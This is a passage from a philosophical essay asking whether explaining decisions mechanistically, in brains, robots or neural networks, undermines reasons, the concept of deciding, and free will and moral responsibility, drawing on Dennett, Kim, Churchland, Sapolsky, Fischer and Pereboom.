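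Dennett thinks the example misleads people because the mechanism is so simple. If a physiologist produced twenty volumes of fine print describing how the man's brain controls all of his behaviour, nothing would follow about whether a given action was reasonable. A calculator has to answer 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, and that doesn't cast doubt on the answer. Someone who predicts the calculator's answer from its wiring assumes neither that the answer will be right nor that it will be wrong.

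He makes a similar point about arguments. People can argue with a causal chain, though this is sometimes denied, because an argument makes sounds that affect a listener's ears and brain. The effect of an ordinary request depends on its meaning. But if someone creeps up behind a friend and yells "flinch, please!", the friend flinches at the noise, not in order to comply, and would have flinched just the same if the words had been in a language the friend didn't speak.

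This account explains the surgeon's finding better than Malcolm's principle does. Because of the lesion, nothing the man learned about his father and no sum of money would have got him to say the word. The discovery ruled out his reasons as an explanation because it showed that they made no difference. The twenty volumes would presumably show that reasons do make a difference to most of what he does.

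### Kim's principle

Jaegwon Kim thought Goldman's account was too easy. His *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989) held that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. If the man's desire and his neural state are each enough to make him climb, then his climbing has two sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two bullets at the same moment. It would be very odd if every human action were like that. If the desire and the neural state are too closely connected to be separate causes, perhaps each is only part of a single cause. And the desire surely has to move the man's arm through his neurons, not directly.

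Kim concluded that two such explanations can coexist only if someone can say how they are related. He saw two possibilities.

The first is identity. If the desire is the neural state, there is one cause and in effect one explanation, which people can give in two vocabularies, so the man's reason hasn't been displaced. But two people with differently organised brains can both want a hat back, so wanting a hat back doesn't seem to be any one type of neural state. Davidson's view required only that each particular desire be some neural event. Critics then asked whether that event made the man climb because it was a desire for a hat or because of its electrical properties.

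The second is dependence, where the desire and the neural state are distinct but the man has the desire because of his neural state. The two explanations are then not independent, so the principle allows both. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, describes how Kim later came to regard such dependent mental causes as "a gimmick with no meaning", since the physical cause is enough without them. Moore proposes treating dependent explanations the same way. Once there is a complete explanation of how sleep restores the connections between neurons, "she slept because she was tired" would be unnecessary, and people could drop it.

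If identity fails and dependence isn't enough, complete neuroscience leaves reasons with nothing to explain, as Malcolm said. Kim himself wrote in 1989 that everyday psychology and neuroscience compete to explain the same things and that one of them must be given up. According to McIntyre's *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* (2002), Kim meant everyday psychology, though he suggested that people could keep it if they stopped treating explanation as its purpose.

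McIntyre objects that the way minds depend on brains doesn't determine which explanations are good ones. People always explain an event under some description, and a different description may call for a different explanation. Gibb thinks, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, that the explanatory exclusion principle relies on an implausible view of what makes two explanations the same or different.

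McIntyre's objection is more useful here, because an explanation is complete only as an answer to a particular question. "Why did this muscle contract at 9.02?" and "Why did he climb the ladder instead of buying a new hat?" are questions about the same morning. The neural account is a complete answer to the first. It also contains enough information to answer the second, but someone would have to work out which of the billions of neural facts would have been different if he had gone to the shop.

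### What makes the difference?

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets out the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

- Mental properties are distinct from physical ones, although the physical ones guarantee them.
- Every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms.
- Some events have causal explanations in mental terms.
- An event with a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties has none in terms of another.

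People who identify desires with neural states reject the first claim. Malcolm thought anyone who accepted the second had to give up the third. Weslake rejects the fourth, using James Woodward's theory of causation. On that theory, A causes B if changing A, while leaving everything else alone as far as possible, would change B.

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use a stricter test. F makes a difference to G if and only if:

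- G would occur if F were present, and
- G would not occur if F were absent.

Their example, from Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. When it pecks at a crimson target, the target's being crimson is enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. So the target's being red, rather than its being crimson, made the difference to whether the pigeon pecked.

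The same test works on the robot. Route A takes 12 minutes and route B takes 9. Suppose the robot's circuits store numbers as ones and zeros, and count anything above 0.8 volts as a one. One of the ones in B's total happens to be at 1.03 volts. At 1.02 volts the total would still have been 9 and the robot would still have taken B. With A's total fixed at 12, four possible causes of its taking B do as follows:

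| Possible cause | If present, does it always take B? | If absent, does it take A? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact voltages | Yes | No, slightly different voltages can store the same total |
| B's total is exactly 9 | Yes | No, it would also take B at 10 |
| B's total is under 20 | No, it would take A at 15 | Yes |
| B's total is lower than A's | Yes | Yes |

Only the last one passes. The voltages are enough to send the robot along B, but they include much irrelevant detail. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion* because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of Kim's principle.

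List and Menzies apply this to an experiment that Woodward had discussed in a paper on mental causation. Richard Andersen's group recorded from neurons in monkeys' brains and used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The relevant signal was the neurons' average firing rate. Many different sequences of firing give the same average, so if one neuron had fired a moment later, the monkey would presumably have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention made the difference and that the exact sequence of firing did not.

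This depends on how finely balanced the monkey's choice was. If a slightly different sequence would have sent its hand elsewhere, the exact sequence also made a difference, and both count as causes. List and Menzies accept this, and think experiments have to show whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one, the reverse, or neither. Malcolm and Kim, by contrast, thought philosophers could settle the matter in advance.

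The test is probably too strict as an account of causation. List and Menzies also discuss a patient who recovers after taking 150 mg of a drug, when any dose of 150 mg or more would have worked. By their test, taking exactly 150 mg didn't cure the patient, because 200 mg would have worked too. Most people would say it did. Woodward agrees with Menzies that thinking about interventions helps with Kim's problem, but in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* he rejects the requirement that a cause fit its effect this closely. Without that requirement, the voltages and the totals can both be causes, with the totals just more informative to mention, and that is enough to answer Malcolm.

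"He wanted his hat" explains why he went up the ladder and not to the shop, without describing what pushed him. Someone on Kim's side might object that a cause has to produce its effect, not just make a difference to it, and that currents turn the robot's motors while totals don't push anything. That may be how physical causes operate, but the explanation about the hat doesn't depend on identifying a cause of that kind.

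A more awkward problem is that the average firing rate, which is also a fact about neurons, passes the test as well as the intention does. The argument favors reasons only over explanations that are too detailed, and a neuroscientist can choose a less detailed one. Kim's question then returns as a question about how the intention is related to the firing rate. It seems more plausible here than it did before that the two are identical, because in these monkeys each intention corresponds to its own pattern of average rates.

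The robot example doesn't refute the view that agency concepts should be reserved for phenomena not yet understood, either. "B's total is lower than A's" is part of the engineer's own description, and the test doesn't show that it amounts to a belief that B is quicker. McCarthy's definition of deliberate action, which also depends on what would have happened otherwise, has the same limitation.

### Are explanations by reasons only sketches?

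Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about psychology as a whole. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler tasks, or by drawing boxes for memory and attention with arrows between them. In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver call such explanations *mechanism sketches*, which describe what some parts of a mechanism do but leave out what or where those parts are. When researchers fill in the gaps, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

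This connects psychological explanation to ignorance, since on their view it is incomplete until those gaps are filled. But it doesn't support the ignorance thesis, because filling in a sketch doesn't show that the sketch was wrong. Suppose the shopkeeper draws one box for "works out the times" and another for "picks the quicker route", with an arrow between them. The engineer can fill in both boxes with code and circuits, and the drawing will still be correct.

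Daniel Weiskopf replied in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011) that some psychological models are complete as they stand. A good model can show how an ability depends on its causes, and predict what would happen if they changed, even if its components don't match separate parts of the brain. Some models even contain parts their makers know are fictional. In one of his examples, a model of how people recognise objects, certain signals travel in effect infinitely fast. Nothing in a brain does that, but it lets the model represent which features belong to the same object.

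Piccinini and Craver could say that the infinitely fast signals mark where the model is still a sketch, and it is hard to disagree in this case, because one naturally wants to know what the brain does instead. They also have a good point about evidence. If a psychologist's model has two separate memory stores, but damage to either always destroys both, something is wrong with the model. But Weiskopf can accept that neurons provide evidence about a psychological model and still hold that the model can explain something before anyone has listed them.

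The two sides have since moved closer together. Craver and David Kaplan argued in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that mechanists never had to require every detail, only the relevant ones. By that standard, an explanation of why the robot took B can leave out that one bit was at 1.03 volts. If the relevant details are the ones that make a difference, an explanation in terms of totals may be complete, and it is not obvious why an explanation in terms of a person's reasons couldn't be complete too.

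Recent work on neural networks has turned this into a practical problem. *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. To test the description, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. If the algorithm describes the network, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. An engineer who suspects that a region of the robot's memory holds B's total could replace that region's contents with those from a day when the total was 14. If the engineer is right, the robot should then take A.

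The test needs some limit on how researchers match the algorithm to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They even matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. So a claim to have found a reason inside a mechanism means very little unless the way of locating it is fairly simple.

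Ma and Rui's experiment with rhyming couplets met this condition because they replaced activity at a single known place. The claim that a model "has planned the rhyme by the end of the first line" began as a sketch for every model they tested, and the results supported it for only one.

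## When a phenomenon is explained, is its concept kept or dropped?

Chemists found that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules and lightning as an electrical discharge. Nobody concluded that water, heat or lightning did not exist. In other cases, explaining a phenomenon led people to drop a concept. Few people now think that phlogiston leaves a log as it burns, that vital spirit keeps animals alive, or that witches make cattle sick. Philosophers call it *reduction* when scientists identify something with part of a newer theory, as they did with water, and *elimination* when scientists conclude that the thing never existed.

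Many of the dropped concepts were introduced to explain something whose own concept survived. Chemists gave up phlogiston but kept the concept of burning, physicists gave up the heat fluid *caloric* but kept heat, and biologists gave up vital spirit but kept life. People could recognise burning, heat and life before they had any good theory of them. A concept therefore seems more likely to survive if it names what people want to explain than if it names a proposed explanation. There are exceptions, such as genes, which biologists first proposed to explain inheritance and still accept.

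"Decision" can refer to visible behavior or to an inner event that causes it. A waiter who watches a woman hesitate between the soup and the fish and then order the soup would say she decided, whatever was going on inside her. But people also say she ordered the soup *because* she had decided to, which treats the decision as the cause. Neuroscientists might find no such inner event, but she would still have decided in the first sense.

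Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished explaining something from *explaining it away* in a 2008 essay, which *Seq Rerun Explaining vs Explaining Away* summarises. Scientists explained the rainbow, which still exists, but explained away the gnomes that people once believed lived in mines. Yudkowsky's test is to trace what caused the belief. If a man believes he is wearing socks because light bounced off them into his eyes, the explanation of his belief includes the socks. If he sees a mirage of a lake, the explanation includes hot air and bent light but no lake.

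This works well for gnomes and lakes, but less well when people disagree about what the explanation contains. Chemists believed in phlogiston because they saw things burn. The correct explanation of burning involves oxygen, but people can still disagree about whether "phlogiston" named nothing or was a bad name for oxygen. Similarly, a full explanation of why the waiter thinks the woman decided will include some activity in her neurons, and someone will still have to judge whether that activity was a decision. Philosophers had the same trouble with sensations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Cornman took Rorty to mean that talk about sensations denotes brain states, much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts supposedly denotes electrical discharges. On that reading, it is hard to tell whether Rorty was eliminating sensations or reducing them.

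### Churchland's case against beliefs and desires

Churchland (1981) argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that science may drop the concepts of belief and desire, as it dropped phlogiston. It would probably then drop the concept of a decision too, since people usually explain a decision by what someone believed and wanted.

Churchland thinks that everyday talk about minds is a theory, which he calls *folk psychology*. Like any theory, it could be false, even if everyone grew up with it. It has rough laws. For example, if someone wants a result, believes that an action will bring it about, and is able to act, they will do it unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan. He compares this to the law that a body of mass *m* under a force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*, except that the psychological law has places for propositions, such as "it will rain", instead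 of numbers.

Churchland has three complaints about folk psychology. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how infants learn before they have language. It has barely improved since Sophocles, and it covers less than it used to, because people have stopped attributing anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. Finally, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and beliefs and desires so far have no place in it. Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

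He also speculates about life without it. He estimates that the fibres joining the two halves of a brain can carry at least 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. If implants linked people's brains in the same way, people might give up sentences altogether and stop thinking of one another as believing and wanting things that sentences express.

The complaint about sleep and memory has little force against the concept of deciding, because people never used that concept to explain sleep or memory. The complaint about stagnation has become less convincing. Stich argued in 1983 that the contents of beliefs have no role in scientific psychology, but in *Replies to Critics* he points to thriving research on biases in judgement, on how children come to understand minds, and on autism, all of which refers extensively to beliefs and desires. He adds that these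 researchers might turn out to be using a notion of content importantly different from the everyday one, though he thinks this unlikely. As for the complaint about isolation, the recordings from monkeys that judge moving dots have at least begun to connect deciding with neurons.

Some philosophers reject Churchland's starting point. Bogdan (2015) holds that commonsense psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and that it assumes no particular design of the mind. If so, discoveries about that design can't refute it. That seems right about much everyday talk, but not all of it. For example, a witness who says a driver decided not to brake is ruling out a seizure, and a neurologist could prove the witness wrong.

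Others say that folk psychology describes how a rational person ought to think, so facts about brains can't refute it. Churchland replies that folk psychology's laws rely on logical relations between propositions just as the gas law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody thinks the gas law describes an ideal. Some of folk psychology's laws also don't describe anything admirable, such as the law that people are shattered to learn that what they longed for won't happen.

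Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so that brains and computers could both have it. Churchland objects that this kind of definition could be used to defend any theory, however bad, and he illustrates this with a parody. Alchemists thought that metals shine and melt because of a spirit called mercury. Once chemists had atomic theory, a stubborn alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" only ever meant reflecting light, melting when heated and so on, a functional state that many materials can be in.

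The parody is a good reason not to keep a concept merely because someone can define it by what things do. But some concepts defined this way are useful. Biologists define "predator" by what an animal does, and the word helps them predict how other animals will behave around it. Knowing that the woman wants something hot, and thinks only the soup is hot, helps the waiter predict what she will order, what she will do if the soup has run out, and what would make her complain. The alchemists learned much less from "ensouled by mercury", and Churchland thinks most of their success came from practical skills they learned as apprentices.

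Another popular reply, similar to Malcolm's paradox about asserting mechanism, is that anyone who denies that there are beliefs is apparently expressing one. Paul Churchland borrows an answer from Patricia Churchland, who imagined a seventeenth-century argument that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to deny anything. Each argument assumes the theory in dispute.

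Lycan responds more bluntly to arguments against the obvious, such as a proof that there are no material objects and so that he has no hands. Even if the proof is valid, anyone who is surer that they have hands than that its premises are all true can reject a premise. The woman may likewise be surer that she decided on the soup than that folk psychology is a failed theory. This is persuasive as long as she claims no more than the waiter could see, but she is not entitled to the same certainty that a single event in her brain settled the matter just before she spoke.

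### From a false theory to no such thing

Beliefs can exist even if most of what people think about them is false. Stars existed even though the ancient Greeks were wrong about nearly everything to do with them.

In 1991 Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, observed that eliminativists cross this gap with a theory of *reference*, a theory of what makes a word name something, though they rarely say so. On a *description theory*, a word names whatever fits most of what its users believe about it, so if nothing fits, it names nothing. On a *causal-historical theory*, it names whatever people were suitably connected with when they introduced the word, however wrong they were about it. If the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about a real man who was never inside a fish, most people feel that "Jonah" still names that man, which counts in favour of the causal-historical theory. The theories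 can give very different results:

| Word | Description theory | Causal-historical theory |
|---|---|---|
| "Star", as the Greeks used it | Possibly nothing | The stars |
| "Phlogiston" | Nothing | Perhaps oxygen |
| "Belief", if Churchland is right | Nothing | Perhaps some state of the brain |

Lycan favours the causal-historical theory, and expects "belief" to name some inner state that carries information but has only a few of the properties people ascribe to beliefs. Stich once objected that this theory makes elimination too hard, because it would also let us say that phlogiston exists and chemists were just wrong about it. He had assumed that the correct theory lay somewhere in between, but by 1991 he doubted that there was one. He thought that philosophers who propose a theory of reference are describing people's intuitions about what words name, and that these intuitions give no clear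 answer when a word belongs to a badly mistaken theory. If he is right, and folk psychology is as mistaken as Churchland suspects, the question of whether beliefs exist has no answer. Even if our intuitions did give an answer, Stich couldn't see why it would matter, since slightly different intuitions would have linked words to the world in a different but equally useful way.

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, found a simpler fault in both sides' arguments. To get from "the word 'belief' names nothing" to "there are no beliefs", a philosopher needs the principle that something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" names it. Though this sounds trivial, nobody has shown that it holds for whatever relation the philosopher's theory calls "naming". By the same reasoning, someone who held that a word names only what fits everything its users believe about it could conclude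 that there were no stars in ancient Greek times, because the Greeks had some false beliefs about stars.

Stich reports that the philosopher Frank Jackson, in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (2009), would keep such arguments despite this fault and choose the theory of reference that matters when we ask what exists. Pinder (2016) defends the use of a theory of reference against a related criticism, that people from different cultures have different intuitions about what words refer to.

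It seems more useful to examine each common belief about decisions separately. Many people think that a decision is conscious, happens at one moment, comes before the movement, and depends on the person's reasons. Neuroscientists could refute some of these beliefs and confirm others. We would then know a good deal about deciding, and settling whether the word "decision" still refers to anything wouldn't add much.

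### Can scientists discover that nobody decides?

People still need a word for what happens when someone orders at a restaurant, and an old argument is meant to show that they can keep "decide" whatever scientists find. Parents teach the word by example. A child at an ice-cream counter looks from the chocolate to the strawberry and asks for strawberry, and her father says, "So you decided on strawberry." If "decide" names whatever happens in cases like this, brain scientists could discover what deciding is, but not that nobody does it. Turner (2013), in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*, discusses the best-known version of this *paradigm-case argument*, which Antony Flew made in 1955 about the word "free".

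Peter van Inwagen replied to Flew with a story in which Martians put a tiny device in everyone's brain at birth and use it to control their every thought and action. The Martians would then control all the actions from which people learned the word "free", yet by Flew's argument those actions would still be free. Van Inwagen thought that anyone who discovered the devices should conclude that nobody had ever acted freely. Audi (1986), in *van Inwagen, AN ESSAY ON FREE WILL*, reports van Inwagen's view that people can teach the word even if no actions are free. The history of "witch" supports him, since people taught that word by pointing at women who had no magical powers.

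Whether "decide" applies is less clear, because it depends on how the device works. If the Martians only gave the child her love of strawberry, she still looked, compared and picked, so it seems right to say that she decided, whether or not she was free. If the Martians moved her lips directly, and would have done so whatever she preferred, a Martian decided. She would be like the remote-controlled puppets in Stich's objection to Dennett.

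Turner defends a version of the argument in which a word's meaning has to fit both the usual examples and the more important things people believe about them. He illustrates this with the word "solid". People tend to say that a solid object has no empty space in it. Physicists tell us that bricks are mostly empty space, but bricks are still solid because the forces between their particles make them behave much as people expected. If instead every object were a thin shell around a vacuum, and a demon instantly covered any cut with new surface, nothing would be solid, even if people had always used bricks as examples of solid things.

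If a neuroscientist finds that the child's neurons compared the two flavours, the discovery is like finding empty space in a brick. Her preference still affects what she asks for, as everyone supposed. Finding that a Martian moves her lips is more like the case of the demon, because the comparison that everyone took to be the source of her choice had no effect.

Mark Heller's *The mad scientist meets the robot cats* (1996) borrows another Martian story, from Hilary Putnam. Putnam thought that if all cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, they would still be cats, and we would have been badly wrong about cats. Heller suggests that "free action" might work the same way. "Decide" seems harder to keep than "cat" after such a discovery, because saying that the child decided partly means that the choice was made in the child and not on Mars.

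The argument doesn't settle whether the delivery robot decides. The paradigm cases of deciding are people, and someone who shares McDermott's worry about wishful names can accept the argument and still ask whether the robot is enough like people.

### Parts that do not decide

Suppose a neuroscientist explains the child's choice by finding a small region of her brain that receives information about both flavours and decides between them. This explanation would still rely on Dennett's "loan of intelligence", because explaining how the region decides would require a smaller decider inside it, and so on forever. A successful explanation of deciding therefore has to end in parts that don't decide, just as an explanation of wetness ends in atoms that aren't wet.

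An account of deciding that still contains a decider is unfinished. If we say that an account without a decider must be about something else, then no account could ever explain deciding, and we would know this before anyone had looked at a brain. So we shouldn't give up the word "deciding" just because such an explanation succeeds.

Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* describes a 2026 paper in which the neuroscientist Tom James comes close to this mistake. Scientists usually place decisions between perception and action, which he calls the "sandwich model". He argues that the brain has sensory and motor processes but no separate decision process. Sensing and moving affect each other continuously, and together they select an action. James doesn't deny that people make decisions, because the word describes their behaviour well. In effect he keeps the decision as a description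 of observable behaviour and drops the separate inner event that was supposed to cause it.

James's main example is a wall-following robot made of a few simple sensory and motor modules. It seems to have a strategy, but James says we know it makes no decisions because nobody built in a system for making them. He is probably right about this robot, but a better reason is that it doesn't compare alternatives. If following the wall took it in circles, it would presumably go on circling. The reason can't be that it lacks a part that decides, because if deciding required such a part, that part would need its own decider, and so on, a regress James also rejects. The delivery robot has no part that decides either, only parts that add and compare, yet it changes its route when the roadworks arrive.

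James also holds that decisions can't cause actions, because only physical things have physical effects. This is related to Kim's exclusion principle. James compares a decision to an object's centre of mass, a mathematical point that can't push anything. But an engineer can correctly explain that a lorry tipped over because its centre of mass was too high. James also compares a decision to a university taking action during a protest, where "the university" stands for officials who held meetings and phoned the police. That description is too coarse for someone who wants to know who made the call, but it may still be true. Both comparisons suggest that "she decided" can be a correct explanation that leaves out the details, which is more than James wants to allow.

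How much human behaviour fits his model is a question about brains, and he has only begun to work on the experiments needed to answer it. Catching a ball may well involve no stage between seeing and moving. The model is harder to apply to someone who spends two weeks choosing between jobs, since little of what they see or do in that time bears on either job.

The opposite mistake is to define "decision" to fit some mechanism and then conclude that the mechanism decides. If deciding means producing one of several possible outputs, a vending machine decides, but we learn nothing about people from that. Churchland jokes that alchemists could make gold, in the weak sense of something with enough of gold's obvious properties. Making real gold required knowing what gives gold those properties.

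In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes how people can change the subject without noticing. In an invented dialogue, one speaker hopes to make an AI safe by making it honest, so that it reveals what its plans would lead to. When the other asks how, the first suggests training a second system to read facts off the AI's internal workings. That could be useful, but honesty had seemed promising because an honest AI would speak from the same point of view from which it plans, so nothing behind its plans would stay hidden. The speaker still calls the new proposal honesty, but it lacks this advantage, because the second system looks at the AI from outside and may miss a great deal.

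Benson-Tilsen similarly complains that *utility functions*, which assign a number to each possible outcome, capture only some of what people mean by wanting. Giving up the concept of wanting wouldn't help much, because people would still have to say what determines the results an AI steers towards, and they would tend to reinvent wanting under another name, with more mistakes.

Benson-Tilsen proposes an admittedly untested remedy, which is to work on related concepts such as "action" and "decision" together, and to collect examples and statements that a better concept should fit. For "decision", the collection might include the statement that a person who decides compares options, can change course on new information, can put the question off, and normally stops deliberating once it is settled. The delivery robot compares routes, responds to roadworks, and stops comparing once it has sent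 a route to its motors. But it can't put the question off, or wonder whether arriving early is what matters this morning. Its engineer can fairly claim to have explained some of what people do when they decide, and neuroscientists can check whether people do those things in a similar way.

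## Is a choice free if its mechanism is known?

Suppose neuroscientists trace a cashier's decision to steal £50 from the till through every neuron involved. Many people would accept that he decided to steal but feel that he was less free than they had thought, and perhaps less to blame. They might feel this because his act had causes, or because somebody now knows what the causes were. If having causes takes away freedom, he was never free, but if being understood takes it away, he was free until the neuroscientists finished their work.

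David Hume thought a choice could be free even if it had causes and someone knew them. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that however free we feel, a spectator can usually infer what we will do from our motives and character. When spectators can't, they assume they could if they knew our situation, our temper and our "most secret springs". Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act as we choose. A man in a room has this power if he would stay if he chose to stay and leave if he chose to leave. He would lose it if he were chained, but not if a spectator could predict his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* quotes an earlier distinction of his between liberty as the opposite of violence and liberty as the absence of causes. Hume thought only the first was worth preserving.

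He also thought that blame requires causes. The theft reflects badly on the cashier only if something in him, such as greed, caused it, because we could learn nothing about him from an uncaused theft.

Hume's definition counts too many choices as free. A woman who washes her hands eighty times a day because of a compulsion does what she chooses, and nobody has chained her, but she doesn't seem free. Whether a choice is free also depends on how the person comes to make it.

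### Biology not yet discovered

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky thinks nobody is free. According to *A Critical Review of Determined*, a response to his 2023 book, his central claim is that "free will" is what we call a biological system we haven't yet understood. Spinoza made a similar point about people who are aware of their actions but not of the causes. *On free will or the lack thereof*, an interview (Sapolsky, Mikhailova and Friedman, 2022), repeats a line Sapolsky wrote in 2004 about free will hiding in the gaps in neuroscience: "those crawl spaces are certainly shrinking".

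His main argument is different. In an excerpt from the book, Sapolsky (2024), in *You did it of your own free will?*, works backwards from an action. Applied to the cashier, it goes roughly like this:

1. His hand moved because certain neurons fired, and they fired because of what he had just seen, remembered or felt.
2. His hormones over the previous hours and days affected how he reacted to those things, and his experiences over the previous months and years had changed the neurons themselves.
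3. His adolescence, his childhood, his mother's womb, his genes and the culture of his ancestors had shaped the brain that had those experiences.
4. He had little or no control over any of this.
5. Nothing else went into the theft.
6. So he didn't steal of his own free will.

None of these steps refers to what anybody knows. In the interview, Sapolsky says that to demonstrate free will, someone would have to show him a neuron that would have done the same thing regardless of the person's sleep, blood sugar, childhood and genes. An undiscovered hormone influences a neuron just as much as a well-known one does. So by his test, there was never any free will in the parts of behavior that science hasn't explained, and new discoveries only make it harder to believe in.

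The compatibilist philosopher John Martin Fischer, in his review of Sapolsky's *Determined*, objects that Sapolsky in effect defines free will as the absence of determining causes, then spends the book showing that behaviour has them. Step 6 follows only if freedom requires control over everything that made us who we are, and Fischer finds no argument for that requirement. Most philosophers would want such an argument. *As If You Had a Choice* (Stanford Magazine, 2023) reports a survey of more than 1,700 philosophers in which most were compatibilists and only 11% said there is no free will.

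Sapolsky describes a graduation ceremony where a man is emptying the bins. He argues that if the man and one of the graduates had swapped genes, wombs and childhoods, they would also have swapped places. Fischer replies that this just restates determinism and doesn't show that either of them acted unfreely in the life they actually had. Fischer seems right about freedom, but the example still gives the graduate a good reason to be modest.

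Sapolsky also argues from history. People once blamed epileptics for their seizures, but in 1808 a court acquitted someone who had fatally injured another person during one. Sapolsky expects that, as scientists explain the rest of our behaviour, we will stop blaming people for that too. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. A seizure moves a man's arm whatever he thinks about hitting people, so finding the seizure shows that his reasons had no influence. Finding the lesion showed the same about Dennett's man who couldn't say "father". If doctors had instead traced the blow to a grudge and a plan, they would have learned just as much about its causes, but this would not have excused him.

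### A mechanism that responds to reasons

Fischer had worked out an alternative with Mark Ravizza in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the mechanism that produced an action responds to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean only the process that actually led to the action, such as deliberation, habit or a seizure. To test it, we imagine the same process with different reasons. If the cashier who took the money would have left it alone on noticing a camera, or on hearing that it was for a colleague's funeral, the process responds to reasons. A seizure does not respond to reasons, because a camera would not have stopped it.

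They test the process, rather than whether the person could have done otherwise, because of a kind of example invented by Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a gang has secretly put a device in the cashier's head that will make him take the money if he shows any sign of leaving it. He shows no such sign, thinks it over and steals for his own reasons, so the device never switches on. He couldn't have left the money, but it would be odd to excuse him because of a device that did nothing. The theft came from his own deliberation, which responds to reasons.

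On this account, only some kinds of explanation excuse an action, and knowing the mechanism can support a claim that someone is responsible. A detective who watched the theft couldn't tell whether the device had switched on. A neuroscientist could examine the cashier's brain, find that the device had stayed off while he weighed the money against the chance of getting caught, and report that the theft was his own doing.

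Courts already address a similar question without needing a separate thing called free will. *Free will beyond confusion* notes that under German law, anyone over 14 is criminally responsible unless something, such as an illness, impairs their insight or control.

Fischer and Ravizza set a middle standard for how responsive to reasons a mechanism must be for a person to be responsible for his actions. If it had to respond to every good reason, nobody would be responsible for acting badly. Responding to just one possible reason isn't enough either, since a thief who would leave the money only if the notes had even serial numbers is hardly in control of himself. They require the mechanism to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, and to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case. The person must also have come to see himself as a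 fair target for praise and blame.

The requirement about acting is probably too weak. Alfred Mele imagined a man so afraid of going outdoors that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would leave if the house caught fire. The man recognises the reasons to attend and would act on one extreme reason to go out, so he seems to pass the test, but few of us would blame him for missing the wedding.

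A second difficulty is telling when the process is the same. If the cashier had seen a camera and panicked, would that still have been his ordinary deliberation? Fischer and Ravizza rely on intuition to decide. McCarthy had the same trouble saying what it means to change a machine's intention and nothing else.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom thinks that someone can pass every test of this sort and still not deserve blame. His argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later work, concerns a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for personal gain. In every version Plum's reasoning responds to reasons, and he is content with the desires he acts on. The versions differ in how he came to reason so selfishly:

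1. Neuroscientists can affect his brain by remote control. Just before he considers the murder, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he would reason this way and kill her.
3. His community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

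Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. If Pereboom is right, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else whose actions have determining causes outside their control.

The neuroscientists understand Plum's brain and use what they know to manipulate him. Pereboom replaces them with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effects. Nobody now understands Plum's brain or intends to manipulate him, but Pereboom thinks Plum is still not responsible. If he is right, the causes of Plum's action are enough to threaten his responsibility, even if nobody knows about them. In the fourth case, too, it makes no difference whether anyone ever studies Plum's brain.

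The best-known reply, by Michael McKenna in 2008, starts from the fourth case and reasons back to the first. It isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in the fourth case, because that is what the two sides are arguing about. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, then it isn't obvious in the first case either. McKenna admits that this conclusion sounds wrong at first, but thinks it sounds less wrong once we remember that Plum in the first case weighs his options as other people do.

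Whether Plum has an excuse depends largely on what the button does. If the scientists chose every step of his reasoning, he would be another of Stich's remote-controlled puppets, and the decision would be theirs. Compatibilists could then excuse him without excusing anyone in the fourth case. If the button only puts him in a selfish mood, as a bad night's sleep might, it is much less clear that he has an excuse.

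The more the first case looks like real manipulation, the less it resembles the fourth. But McKenna's reply requires compatibilists to say that a man might be to blame for a murder that somebody else planned and triggered by pressing a button, which many people will find hard to accept.

Even if Pereboom's argument is correct, Plum still made a decision. Pereboom accepts that people deliberate and act for reasons, and denies only that they deserve blame or praise for what they do.

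### People to argue with and people to manage

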